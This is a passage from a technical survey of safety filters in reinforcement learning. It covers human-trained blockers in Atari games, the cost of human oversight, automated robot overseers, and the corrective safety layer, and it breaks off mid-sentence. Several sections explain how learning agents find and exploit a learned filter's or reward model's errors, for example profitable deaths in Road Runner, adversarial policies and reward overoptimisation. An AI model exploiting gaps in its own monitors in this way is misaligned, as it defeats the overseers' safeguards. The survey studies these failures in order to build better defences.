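Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166. The overseer therefore judged about 20,000 observations, which took 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

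Collecting the examples took little human time because the beginner agent attempted the forbidden move often. After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of nonstop watching. Even at about 0.1 seconds per observation, the fastest a person can judge one, it would have taken two weeks.

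So the penalties that teach the agent to behave also make the filter harder to train. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After a person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, and the researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre and some on the right, which is easy in a game but may be impossible with a physical system.

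Hazards that come late in a task take even more human time to guard against. Catastrophes could happen from the start in all three games, but in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. A person would need at least a year to watch all of that. The researchers concluded that their method wouldn't scale to such games, let alone to richer environments.

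They suggested several ways to reduce the human time required. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would lower N, and an agent that looks for catastrophes early would lower ρ. The person could also take breaks while the agent was far from danger or in familiar territory, but the detector that calls them back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, so it would have to be as reliable as the Blocker.

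### Early attempts to save labour

In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), a person demonstrated how to land a simulated drone on a small platform, then watched the agent try and took over when it went wrong. The agent learned the task with 32% less data on average than an agent trained on demonstrations alone, because the corrections covered the situations it handled badly. However, the person supervised the agent throughout, and the agent learned by imitation rather than from rewards.

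Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) described a closer successor to the Blocker in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*. Their agent learned to predict the results of its actions and used these predictions to plan, while a person blocked unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps. A Blocker trained on those steps then took over. They tested this in two small grid worlds, one with fire to avoid and one with water.

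They report that data from the planning agent produced a better Blocker than data from a model-free agent. In the water world, its accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher on average, but their figures show that the gain came from fewer false alarms, which matter less for safety than missed catastrophes. Recall, the share of catastrophic actions that the Blocker catches, averaged 98% with the planning agent's data and 98.5% with the model-free agent's across four training set sizes.

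In the water world, the model-free agent had 188 catastrophes during training without a Blocker and 157 with one. This 16% reduction is surprisingly small, because after 1,000 steps of human labels, both kinds of Blocker caught at least 96% of catastrophic actions in a held-out test. The comparison isn't exact, since a blocked agent may keep proposing moves that an unblocked one learns to avoid. Even so, the Blocker probably did much worse on the states that the agent reached in training than on the test data. The planning agent did better. It had 100 catastrophes without a Blocker and 22 with one, and in the fire world it had 49 without and 7 with.

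*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes another approach, which removes the need for live oversight. It learns a simulator from people's recorded behaviour and trains the agent inside it, with people judging what is unsafe. Unsafe behaviour fell to about a tenth of what reinforcement learning usually requires. It could fall close to zero if the people who provide the recordings can avoid danger. The method had not yet been tested on a real-world task such as robotics.

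### Robots with automated overseers

In 2026, several groups trained real robots with largely automatic overseers. The one in *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the Blocker. A learned model predicts whether the robot's next few steps will lead to a failure that needs human help, such as breaking a fragile object. If the predicted risk is too high, a separate recovery policy acts instead. Both the model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the robot learns.

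Li and colleagues limited human effort to 30 to 60 minutes per task, partly by seeking out failures, as Saunders and colleagues had suggested. An operator steered the robot into the kinds of failure it was likely to meet. Over 50 training episodes on each of three tasks, failures fell by 73.1% on average. In simulation, where training lasted a million steps, they fell by 43.6%, and about 880 to 3,400 episodes per task still ended in failure. Staging failures makes sense only when they do little harm, so it wouldn't work for catastrophes that must never happen.

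Other systems mainly help a robot that is stuck. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the robot's progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes over when progress stalls. Suppose the expected gain is 0.02 per step and the robot spends five steps stuck at 0.4. The shortfall is 0.1, which the system multiplies by the remaining distance of 0.6 to get a risk of 0.06, ignoring a discount for older steps. A robot that progressed steadily while about to crush something would accumulate no shortfall. The system cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, but it still relied on people for rare or unsafe failures.

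The group's later system, UniIntervene++, hands most corrections to automated controllers. Lin and colleagues report that the robot still needed help during 56% of its training steps, though people provided it for only 0.77%. The robot needed less help with practice. On one task, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. People stepped in mostly at the beginning, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states.

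Results like these are hard to compare across papers. Both of the group's papers used HIL-SERL, which relies on a human operator, as a baseline on the same model of arm, but for wiping a whiteboard, the operator controlled 30.5% of steps in one paper and 63.1% in the other. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that AutoSERL, which automates corrections using a single demonstration, matched HIL-SERL on six tasks. In the tests of UniIntervene++, however, AutoSERL succeeded 74% of the time and HIL-SERL 84%.

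The share of steps under human control is also a poor measure of total human work. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that people may take over less often while spending more time on demonstrations, labels and audits. The formula from the Atari tests counts the time a person spends watching, which can be long even if they never intervene. An overseer who takes control for 0.77% of steps but has to watch all of them still works the same number of hours, though with less effort.

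### Labels without people, and when to ask for help

A ready-made model could in principle replace all the human labels. Some researchers judge whether a scene is dangerous using vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a written description. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, tested one such score on a simulated racing car. The score began to fall about 20 steps before a collision, but the drop was largest when obstacles were far away, and near obstacles it was too small to distinguish from zero. Adding a negation to the captions that described safe driving hardly changed the result.

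Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measured how much the picture looked like a car on a racetrack. A car often leaves its normal line before it crashes, so the score could give a useful warning without detecting the obstacle. As a filter, it would probably miss a collision in a scene that otherwise looked normal.

Theory offers some guidance on how far human oversight can shrink. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

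The outlook is better under two further conditions. First, advice for one situation must remain nearly as safe in similar ones, with the added risk growing at most in proportion to the difference between them. Second, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. If the agent then asks for help in situations unlike those it already has advice for, it can ask less and less often while its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. If the top corner in Road Runner really looked unlike the training frames, an agent following this kind of rule might have asked the overseer for help there.

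*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and its questions again become rarer over time. But the guarantee can take very long to become useful. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. For n = 10, halving the bound takes about four million (2²²) times as many steps. Even the small grey image the Road Runner agent received contains 1,764 numbers, so a practical version would need a much more compact description of the screen.

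## Why does a learning agent find the errors of a learned filter, and what reduces them?

A learning agent finds a filter's errors because it repeats whatever pays, and a catastrophic action that gets past the filter sometimes pays well. The agent need not intend to defeat the filter. Four conditions are enough:

1. The filter has an error, so some catastrophic action gets through.
2. The agent's exploration reaches that action.
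3. Getting through earns more than the alternatives.
4. Learning credits the reward to the choice that got through, so the agent makes that choice more often.

All four held in Road Runner, where the early Blocker let through the profitable deaths in the top right corner. The agent took a long time to reach them. If random play produced such a death once in every 10 million frames, the 20,000 frames that trained the Blocker would have had a 0.2% chance of containing one, and the 16 million frames before the death rate surged would have had an 80% chance. The extra points came only after the death, but the agent's discount factor of 0.99 gave a reward 100 steps away 37% of its weight, so those points could still reinforce the moves that led to the corner.

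In ordinary Pong, getting through paid nothing, so an agent that slipped past the Blocker once would not have learned to do it again.

Abel and colleagues argued that blocked actions act like walls in the agent's environment. If so, an action that the filter wrongly allows is a gap in the wall, and an algorithm that is good at finding the most rewarding route will tend to go through the gap if it is on that route.

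### How a miss rate of 0.1% can approach 100%

Suppose a held-out test set contains 10,000 dangerous attempts by a beginner agent. Of these, 9,990 are of kind A, which the filter always blocks, and 10 are of kind B, which it always misses. The measured miss rate is 0.1%.

Suppose A brings a penalty and B a reward, and each round of training doubles the odds of B relative to A. The odds start at 1 to 999. After five rounds the miss rate is 3%, after ten it is 51%, and after twenty it is 99.9%. The filter hasn't changed, but the test result depended on the mix of A and B in the beginner's attempts, and learning changed that mix.

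A smaller test might not reveal B, since a random sample of 1,000 dangerous attempts has a 37% chance of not including B. A larger test helps only if someone examines the attempts the filter missed, because a miss rate of 0.1% doesn't show whether the misses are scattered accidents or one trick that an agent can repeat.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example for a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers in place of a person. The language model produces three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks useful in an ordinary test. But it gives its highest score to the rare answer, which is the worst of the three.

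How much harm this does depends on how strongly training optimises the score. Suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Average quality starts at 0.74 and rises to 0.86 at β = 0.04, because the 0.6 answer almost disappears. At β = 0.005 it falls to 0.55, because the rare answer makes up 69% of the output.

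Experiments with language models show this rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models to score well on grading checklists. On medical questions, a more trusted score rose along with the checklist score, peaked at 31.2% at about step 240, and then declined while the checklist score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which true reward at first grew with the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point and then declined.

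Some errors in a reward model do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Errors cause harm when they favour behaviour that optimisation selects. In a filter, even a uniform error can cause harm, because the filter compares each score with a fixed threshold, and underrating every danger equally would let more of them through.

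### Distribution shift and the search for errors

A filter's miss rate can also rise without any search for errors, through distribution shift, in which the filter's inputs come to differ from its training data. As the robot on the loading dock improves, it reaches tiles that it never visited as a beginner, and the filter may misjudge the dangers there. The robot would have gone to those tiles even with a perfect filter. In a search for errors, however, the misses themselves bring the reward, so learning moves the policy towards them.

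An experiment could separate the two effects by training one agent behind the learned filter and another behind a perfect one, such as a rule that uses the simulator's internal state. Researchers would then run the learned filter on the dangerous actions each agent proposes. Distribution shift can raise the miss rate for both agents, but only the agent trained behind the learned filter could have gained reward from its misses.

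Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed how much a search can add in *Adversarial Policies*. They froze networks that played two-player games with simulated robots, then trained new opponents against them. In one game, a runner has to get past an opponent to reach a finish line. A normal opponent won 47% of the time. The opponent trained against the frozen runner won 86%, even though it never stood up and just lay on the ground in contorted positions.

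The trained opponent won because it had learned body positions that made the runner's network choose badly, not just because its behavior was strange. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this game and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the same trained opponent.

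The search also took little training: each opponent trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of what the frozen networks had received, and had no access to their weights. A frozen network is part of the opponent's environment, just as a frozen filter is part of an inner agent's environment.

The comparison with filters is imperfect because these opponents were rewarded for beating the network, while the Road Runner agent was rewarded for scoring points and benefited from the Blocker's errors only incidentally. The frozen networks also chose movements rather than judging whether actions were safe. Gleave and colleagues found that networks with fewer inputs were harder to exploit, which suggests giving a filter a compact description of the state where possible.

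### Why learned costs come out too low

Many safe learning methods use a cost critic, a network that predicts how much future harm an action will lead to. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared these predictions with the real cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. In both standard algorithms they tested, the critics consistently predicted too little harm.

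One cause is that the algorithm prefers the action with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower prediction is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, for an average of 9. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction is almost always 8. Each prediction is right on average, but choosing the lowest favors actions whose cost is underestimated. Actions with high rewards can then look safe, and the agent takes them.

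This shows that selection can favour dangerous errors even before any of them leads to a reward. A cost critic keeps learning, so each visit that produces a cost signal provides evidence against its mistake, but a frozen Blocker is not corrected in this way.

### Stricter thresholds and repeated retraining

Most remedies try to remove the filter's errors. The simplest is to lower the score at which the filter blocks. This catches dangerous actions that fell just short of the old threshold. But catching a dangerous action that the network rates as almost certainly safe would require a threshold so low that the filter blocked nearly everything.

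Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measured this trade-off with a simulated car. Their filter treats a situation as dangerous if it is too unfamiliar. At the calibrated setting, it recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. At a stricter setting, it recognised 96% of unsafe states but only 85% of safe ones. False alarms may also make the agent more likely to choose an unsafe action that the filter misses, because they block safe actions it might have chosen instead.

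Retraining in rounds removes errors that the agent has already found, as relabelling largely did in Road Runner. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the overseer back whenever the agent's behaviour starts to shift, but someone has to notice the shift. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, watching the 16 million frames before the surge would have taken 18 days without a break. An alarm on the death rate would take much less human time, but it goes off only after some catastrophes have happened.

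Retraining may also leave other errors in place. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the opponent that had beaten it. The runner learned to cope with that opponent, but a new search found another that could beat it. The new opponent won by physically getting in the way instead of confusing the network, so repeated retraining might eventually leave only tricks that are harder to carry out.

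### Training an adversary to find dangers first

Designers can train a separate policy to look for dangers before the agent finds them. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) presents one such method, AdvEx-RL. An adversary first learns to cause as many safety violations as it can, with a bonus for varied behaviour. Its critic learns to predict how much harm an action will lead to, and then serves as the filter. When the predicted harm exceeds a threshold, control passes to a safety policy that has learned to act as differently from the adversary as possible.

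This should reduce the filter's errors by supplying many examples of dangers that a beginner rarely meets. Rahman and colleagues tested it on three navigation tasks while deliberately disturbing the agent's actions. They measured safety as the share of the maximum episode length that passes before the first violation, so an agent that crashes at step 75 of 100 scores 75%. Safety stayed above 75%, better than all seven competing methods.

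The tests provide little evidence about whether a learning agent would find the filter's errors, because the filter was active only after the agent had finished learning. The adversary also trained without the filter, so it learned what is dangerous but not which dangers the filter misses. A more direct remedy would be to reward an adversary for getting past the filter, retrain the filter on the adversary's successes, and repeat. Both approaches need a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm. AdvEx-RL also assumes that the adversary has explored enough to find the worst behaviour, which is hard to check for rare dangers such as B.

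When an agent uses two policies, the safety policy may keep undoing what the other one does. Rahman and colleagues found no such loops in 100,000 test episodes, but Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, saw a robot move back and forth at the edge of a danger zone, even after training had settled. They added a reward for choosing the safety policy's action whenever the critic estimated high risk. This reduced violations, but it couldn't make dangerous actions less rewarding where the critic wrongly estimated low risk, because the extra reward doesn't apply there.

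### Filters that adapt during training

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADVICE, a filter that becomes stricter when accidents increase. It needs no human labels, but the agent must first train for 1,000 episodes without protection. A network then learns to group the safe state-action pairs separately from the unsafe ones. When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds the five most similar stored pairs and allows the action if at least K of them are safe. K starts at 4.

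After each episode, ADVICE compares the share of the last 3 episodes that ended in a violation with the share of the last 25. It raises K if the recent rate is more than one standard deviation above the longer-term rate, and lowers K if it is more than one standard deviation below. If 5 of the last 25 episodes ended in a violation, the longer-term rate is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. Two violations in the last 3 episodes then raise K to 5.

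Under these formulas, K can rise only while the longer-term rate is below one half and fall only while it is above one half, because any other change would need a recent rate above 1 or below 0. Oddly, this means that a filter that fails in most episodes can become looser but not stricter.

In simulated navigation tasks, with five runs per method, ADVICE had about half as many violations as competing methods. The main comparison covers episodes 1,000 to 2,000, after the unprotected phase. The agent using ADVICE took longer, more cautious routes and earned less reward, but doubling the time limit removed most of the reward gap.

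ADVICE can respond to an agent that exploits a miss, because the resulting violations raise K. But if all five similar pairs are safe, no setting of K blocks the action. Replacing a blocked action could also add misses. ADVICE picks the alternative with the highest expected reward among those that pass the filter, so if the filter misjudges a dangerous action with a high expected reward, ADVICE may choose that action itself. If no alternative passes, it executes the action the agent originally proposed.

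*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further conflict for any filter that learns during training. An action may look risky only because the filter has little data about it, but the agent has to try the action to find out whether it is risky.

### Cautious estimates

A filter can also treat unfamiliar situations as unsafe. Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the result of each action, and treated strong disagreement among them as a sign of danger. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions.

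| Filter | Failures | Unfinished runs | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned filter that ignores disagreement | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Learned filter that treats disagreement as danger | 20% | 8% | 38% |

This kind of caution removes some errors and keeps the agent away from unfamiliar places where other errors may remain. But the arm's policy had already finished training, so the experiment tested the filter in unfamiliar situations, not against an agent that was still learning and could find its errors. An agent that learned behind this filter could still benefit from situations where all the networks agree and are wrong.

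Cao and Bansal (2026) describe such a situation in *When World Models Lie*. They trained networks to predict a simulated car's movements, then added a slippery zone where the car went 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low throughout, and a filter that relied on it let the car collide. Their own filter compares each prediction with what happens. As the errors grow, it widens the range of possible outcomes and scores each action by the worst of them.

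They prove that, with high probability, the prediction error exceeds this range in only a limited share of steps. But if that share is 10%, those steps could include every dangerous one. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble those used to calibrate the filter, which may not be true if the agent keeps learning.

Cautious cost critics are based on similar reasoning. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation to their average prediction, so fewer policies count as safe. Gao and colleagues instead store the unsafe states the agent has visited and raise the predicted cost of similar states. In eight simulated tasks, with six runs per method, this reduced violations while keeping rewards about as high as those of other methods.

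Adding the same amount to every prediction worked worse. It lowered rewards, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so it matters where the caution applies. Like the fear model of Lipton and colleagues, the method learns only from unsafe states the agent has already entered.

### Asking a person, and removing the reward

Calling in a person when a situation is unfamiliar can keep the agent from reaching an error in the filter. Saunders and colleagues suggest that nobody would need to be on standby all the time, because the wrapper could block any action that might lead somewhere new and have a person judge later whether it was safe. This works for tasks that can wait, but not for driving in traffic. The system that detects new situations can also make mistakes, as the slippery zone shows.

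With these remedies, the agent still gains reward when the filter misses a catastrophe. If the wrapper can recognise a catastrophe after it happens, it can remove that reward by deducting more than the agent gained. In Road Runner, the game's count of remaining lives would be enough to detect a death. The agent would still have to die at least once in each new way before learning to avoid it, and it might later forget, but the filter would keep blocking the deaths it recognises.

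Freezing the agent's policy keeps it from learning to favor dangerous actions that the filter misses. A test of the filter on that policy's proposals then stays valid as long as conditions don't change, but the agent no longer improves. One compromise is to let the agent learn briefly, test the filter on its latest proposals, and repeat. In the example with A and B, a test after five rounds would have shown that the miss rate had risen about 30-fold, to 3%, while the filter was still blocking 97% of dangerous attempts.

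## How can a wrapper correct an action instead of blocking it?

A wrapper can correct a proposed action by changing it just enough to meet a safety limit. This suits agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as thrust, torque or velocity. If a thrust of 0.50 would take a robot too close to a wall, the wrapper might reduce it to a safe 0.14, and the agent doesn't have to choose again. Dalal and colleagues designed a wrapper of this kind, the safety layer, which comes directly after the policy and computes each correction with a short formula.

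### A model of the next safety signal

The layer monitors safety signals, which are measurable quantities that must stay below a limit, such as a robot's closeness to a wall on a scale where 1 means contact. To judge a proposed action, the layer predicts the signal one step ahead:

next signal ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Here c(s) is the current signal, a is the list of numbers in the action, and g(s) is a list of the same length that gives each number's effect on the signal. To compute g·a, we multiply matching entries and add the results. A small neural network computes g from the state, so the same action can have very different predicted effects in different states. Within any one state, though, doubling the action doubles its predicted effect.

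Each training record contains a state, an action and the state that followed. Training adjusts the network to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and the actual next signal. It doesn't matter who chose the actions or why, so an operator could use old logs from human controllers or other software. Dalal and colleagues used 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and a network with 10 hidden neurons was enough. They then left the model fixed, because further training alongside the agent brought no benefit.

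Accurate predictions didn't guarantee good protection. When the researchers repeated one random action throughout each episode, instead of drawing a new one at every step, the model fitted its data better but the layer worked less well. They attribute this to less varied behaviour in the data.

### The nearest action that meets the limit

Let p be the proposed action and C the limit. The layer looks for the action a that is closest to p and keeps the predicted signal within the limit:

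minimise ½‖a − p‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

If p already meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest acceptable action lies exactly on the limit, so c + g·a = C. To find it, combine the distance and the constraint using a multiplier λ:

L = ½‖a − p‖² + λ(c + g·a − C)

At the solution, the gradient of L with respect to a is zero, which gives a − p + λg = 0, or a = p − λg. Putting this into c + g·a = C gives c + g·p − λ(g·g) = C, and therefore

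λ = (c + g·p − C) / (g·g)

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If it is negative, λ is 0 and the wrapper leaves the action unchanged. Because the problem is convex, the result is the best correction overall, not just a local optimum.

Suppose the signal is 0.85, the limit is 0.9, g = (0.3, 0.1) and the agent proposes (0.5, 0.2). The predicted signal is 0.85 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 1.02, which is 0.12 too high. Since g·g = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.12 / 0.1 = 1.2. The corrected action is (0.5 − 0.36, 0.2 − 0.12) = (0.14, 0.08), and the new prediction is 0.85 + 0.042 + 0.008 = 0.90. The action's first component changes three times as much as the second because it has three times the effect on the signal.

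A riskier proposal of (0.8, 0.3) leads to the same corrected action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this effect action aliasing.

Dalal and colleagues first tried a network that took both the state and the action as inputs, which can represent nonlinear responses. It produced safe corrections, but finding each one took a series of gradient steps that could be slow or settle on a poor solution. With the linear model, computing a correction takes only three lines of code.

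### Four tasks without a violation

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In the two Ball tasks, one on a line and one inside a cube, the agent sets a ball's velocity to follow a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. In the two Spaceship tasks, it controls a ship's thrust in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena, and earns 1,000 points for reaching the target and nothing otherwise. Leaving the permitted region or touching a wall ends the episode.

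The inner agent learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method whose policy outputs a single action instead of probabilities over actions. It ran 10 times per task in three versions: alone, with the safety layer, and with a penalty for coming near a boundary. The penalty version was tested with six widths of the penalised strip, from 0.08 to 0.23. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best width differed between tasks.

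With the layer, the agent had no violations in any run. It also learned faster, and in the Spaceship tasks it was the only version that learned to reach the target reliably. The others kept hitting walls, which sent the ship back to the start before it could collect the reward.

However, the layer enforced tighter limits than those used to count violations. In the Ball tasks, it tried to keep each coordinate between 0.1 and 0.9, but a violation meant leaving the range from 0 to 1. In the Spaceship tasks, it kept a margin of 0.05 from the walls, in a corridor 1 unit wide. A ball that reached 0.95 because of a prediction error would have broken the layer's limit without counting as a violation. The absence of violations therefore shows that errors stayed smaller than the margin. The margin also did not keep the Ball agent from reaching the target, which always stayed between 0.2 and 0.8.

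The counts also come from evaluation episodes, one after each training episode. DDPG explores by adding noise to its actions, and evaluations normally leave that noise out, so the training episodes may have been less safe. The counts exclude the random-action episodes used to train the model, which could also end in violations. An operator who can't accept any violations would need to already have suitable logs for training the model.

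Later tests on similarly simple systems mostly agree with these results. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review that includes experiments, added the layer to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The layer prevented more violations than a penalty for coming close to the limits, and learning was no slower, but the layer needed careful tuning, especially of the slack. In *safe-control-gym* (2021), a set of test problems for robot control, PPO with the layer learned to balance a pole on a cart. It ended up about as safe as two methods that started from a rough physical model, but needed far more training data.

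### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that only one constraint needs correcting at a time. If several do, the layer computes λ for each and corrects only for the constraint with the largest λ. Suppose a robot in a corner can move at most 0.1 towards either of two perpendicular walls and proposes (0.5, 0.4). The λ values are 0.4 and 0.3, so the layer corrects only the first movement and returns (0.1, 0.4), which still sends the robot into the second wall. Dalal and colleagues did not see this problem near corners in their tasks. They suggest treating the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal, or using a general solver that handles all the constraints together.

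The signal must also respond almost linearly to the action. The layer corrects each action so that the predicted signal is exactly at the limit, so even a small underestimate means the real signal exceeds it. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared the layer with other safe learning methods on a range of simulated robots. It worked well on a drone and a simple arm, but on the Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motors, the linear model became inaccurate and violations rose sharply. They trained the model on data from an agent that was already learning, rather than on purely random actions, which may have made the model less accurate.

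The formula is also inaccurate when objects keep moving by themselves, because it predicts that the signal will stay the same whenever the action is zero. This is correct for the ball, whose velocity is the action, but a spaceship coasting towards a wall keeps getting closer with its engines off. The slack has to be large enough to cover this error.

Another assumption is that a correction over one or a few steps can prevent the harm, which isn't true for the fast robot on the wet floor.

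Finally, some permitted action has to be strong enough to bring the signal within the limit. Suppose the signal has already reached 0.95, the limit is still 0.9, and g is only (0.03, 0.01). If each motor accepts values from −1 to 1, the strongest possible action lowers the signal by 0.04, to 0.91. For a proposed action of (0.5, 0.2), the formula gives (−1.51, −0.47), but the first motor can't go below −1.

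In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when no correction is good enough. Three simulated agents had to reach their targets without colliding, and a solver corrected all their actions together. There were no collisions in normal conditions. The solver failed to find an acceptable correction in 20.9% of episodes when the agents started in unsafe positions, and in 56.7% when random disturbances moved them. Compared with unprotected agents, the corrections prevented only 84% of collisions in the first case and 42% in the second.

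They let the solver exceed a limit, with a large penalty for doing so. It minimises ‖a − p‖² + ρ(ε₁ + ε₂ + …), where each ε is the amount by which one limit is exceeded and ρ is 1,000. If ρ is large enough, the answer is the same as before whenever an acceptable correction exists. Otherwise, the solver picks an action that exceeds the limits only slightly instead of failing. This prevented about 98% of collisions in both difficult conditions, but about one collision still occurred for every two training episodes.

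Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022). The figures below are the percentages of steps that broke a safety rule.

| Task | Unprotected agent, after training | Safety layer, after training | Safety layer, during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running with a speed limit | 95.3% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9% | 7.0% | 18.3% |
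| Flying a set path | 48.4% | 18.8% | 39.4% |
| Moving to a goal past hazards | 5.4% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Pushing a cube past an obstacle | 12.6% | 6.3% | 12.9% |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8% | 2.6% | 4.0% |

The layer reduced violations in every task but never brought them close to zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the linear model and to its looking only one step ahead. Their test was also harder than the original one. The safety signal was 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise, so the agent got no warning as it approached a limit. The model also learned alongside the agent instead of beforehand, and the layer made no corrections during a warm-up period. These results are weak evidence about a well-tuned layer with a smooth signal, but they do show that the original success depended on that setup.

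### Could an agent exploit the layer's errors?

The layer relies on a learned model, so an agent could in principle learn to propose actions whose danger the model underestimates. But exploitation also requires that getting past the filter increase the agent's reward, and the Ball and Spaceship tasks did not meet that condition. Crossing a boundary ended the episode, so the agent lost any reward it might still have earned.

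The speed-limit task meets that condition. The robot, a four-legged ant, earns reward for distance covered, and breaking the limit doesn't end the run by itself. By the end of training, an ant without the layer was speeding almost all the time. With the layer, the ant broke the limit more often after training than it had on average during training. This didn't happen in any of the other five tasks.

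Violations could rise with skill because the agent learns to favour the model's mistakes. A simpler explanation is that a beginner can't run fast enough to break the limit. Comparing this ant with one trained behind an exact speed check could distinguish the two explanations.

A layer may also work less well when the task conflicts with the limit. In one test in *safe-control-gym*, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a path that went outside its permitted area. The agent with the layer couldn't stay fully within the limits while trying to follow the path. A controller that planned ahead using a learned correction to its physical model stayed inside the area.

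### Corrections that look further ahead

Several successors replace the one-step prediction with a cost critic's forecast of long-term harm. Zhang and colleagues' Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) first trains the policy with a penalty whenever the critic's estimate exceeds 0.1. It then corrects each proposed action in small steps that lower the estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation certain to happen 100 steps ahead adds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 to the estimate, so USL can react long before the violation.

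USL reduced speeding to 0.6% of steps, compared with 5% using only the trained policy and 39% using only the corrections. The corrections alone did badly because an agent whose policy favors full speed proposes actions far from any safe one. The method makes at most 20 adjustments of 0.05, so it can move each motor command by at most 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. More adjustments might help, but the corrections already made each decision about five times slower than with no safety method.

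The safe action closest to the agent's original choice doesn't always earn the most reward. If an obstacle is ahead, braking may be a small change to the action and swerving a large one, but swerving may lose less reward. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) therefore train a second policy to edit the first one's actions. The editor is trained to keep future harm low while giving up as little expected reward as possible compared with the original action. On some navigation and racing tasks, violations fell to about one in 2,000 steps. The editor has to learn which actions are unsafe, so it can't prevent violations early in training.

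USL's corrections may also favour actions whose harm the cost critic underestimates. Gao and colleagues argue that this bias also arises when an algorithm shifts a policy's actions along the critic's gradient, and USL's corrections follow that gradient.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, combine a longer view with a one-line correction. Their critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay on its feet for a set number of steps. Five networks make this prediction, and the method gives more weight to the pessimistic ones. It then approximates the critic as linear around the proposed action. If the safety estimate would fall too far, it adds

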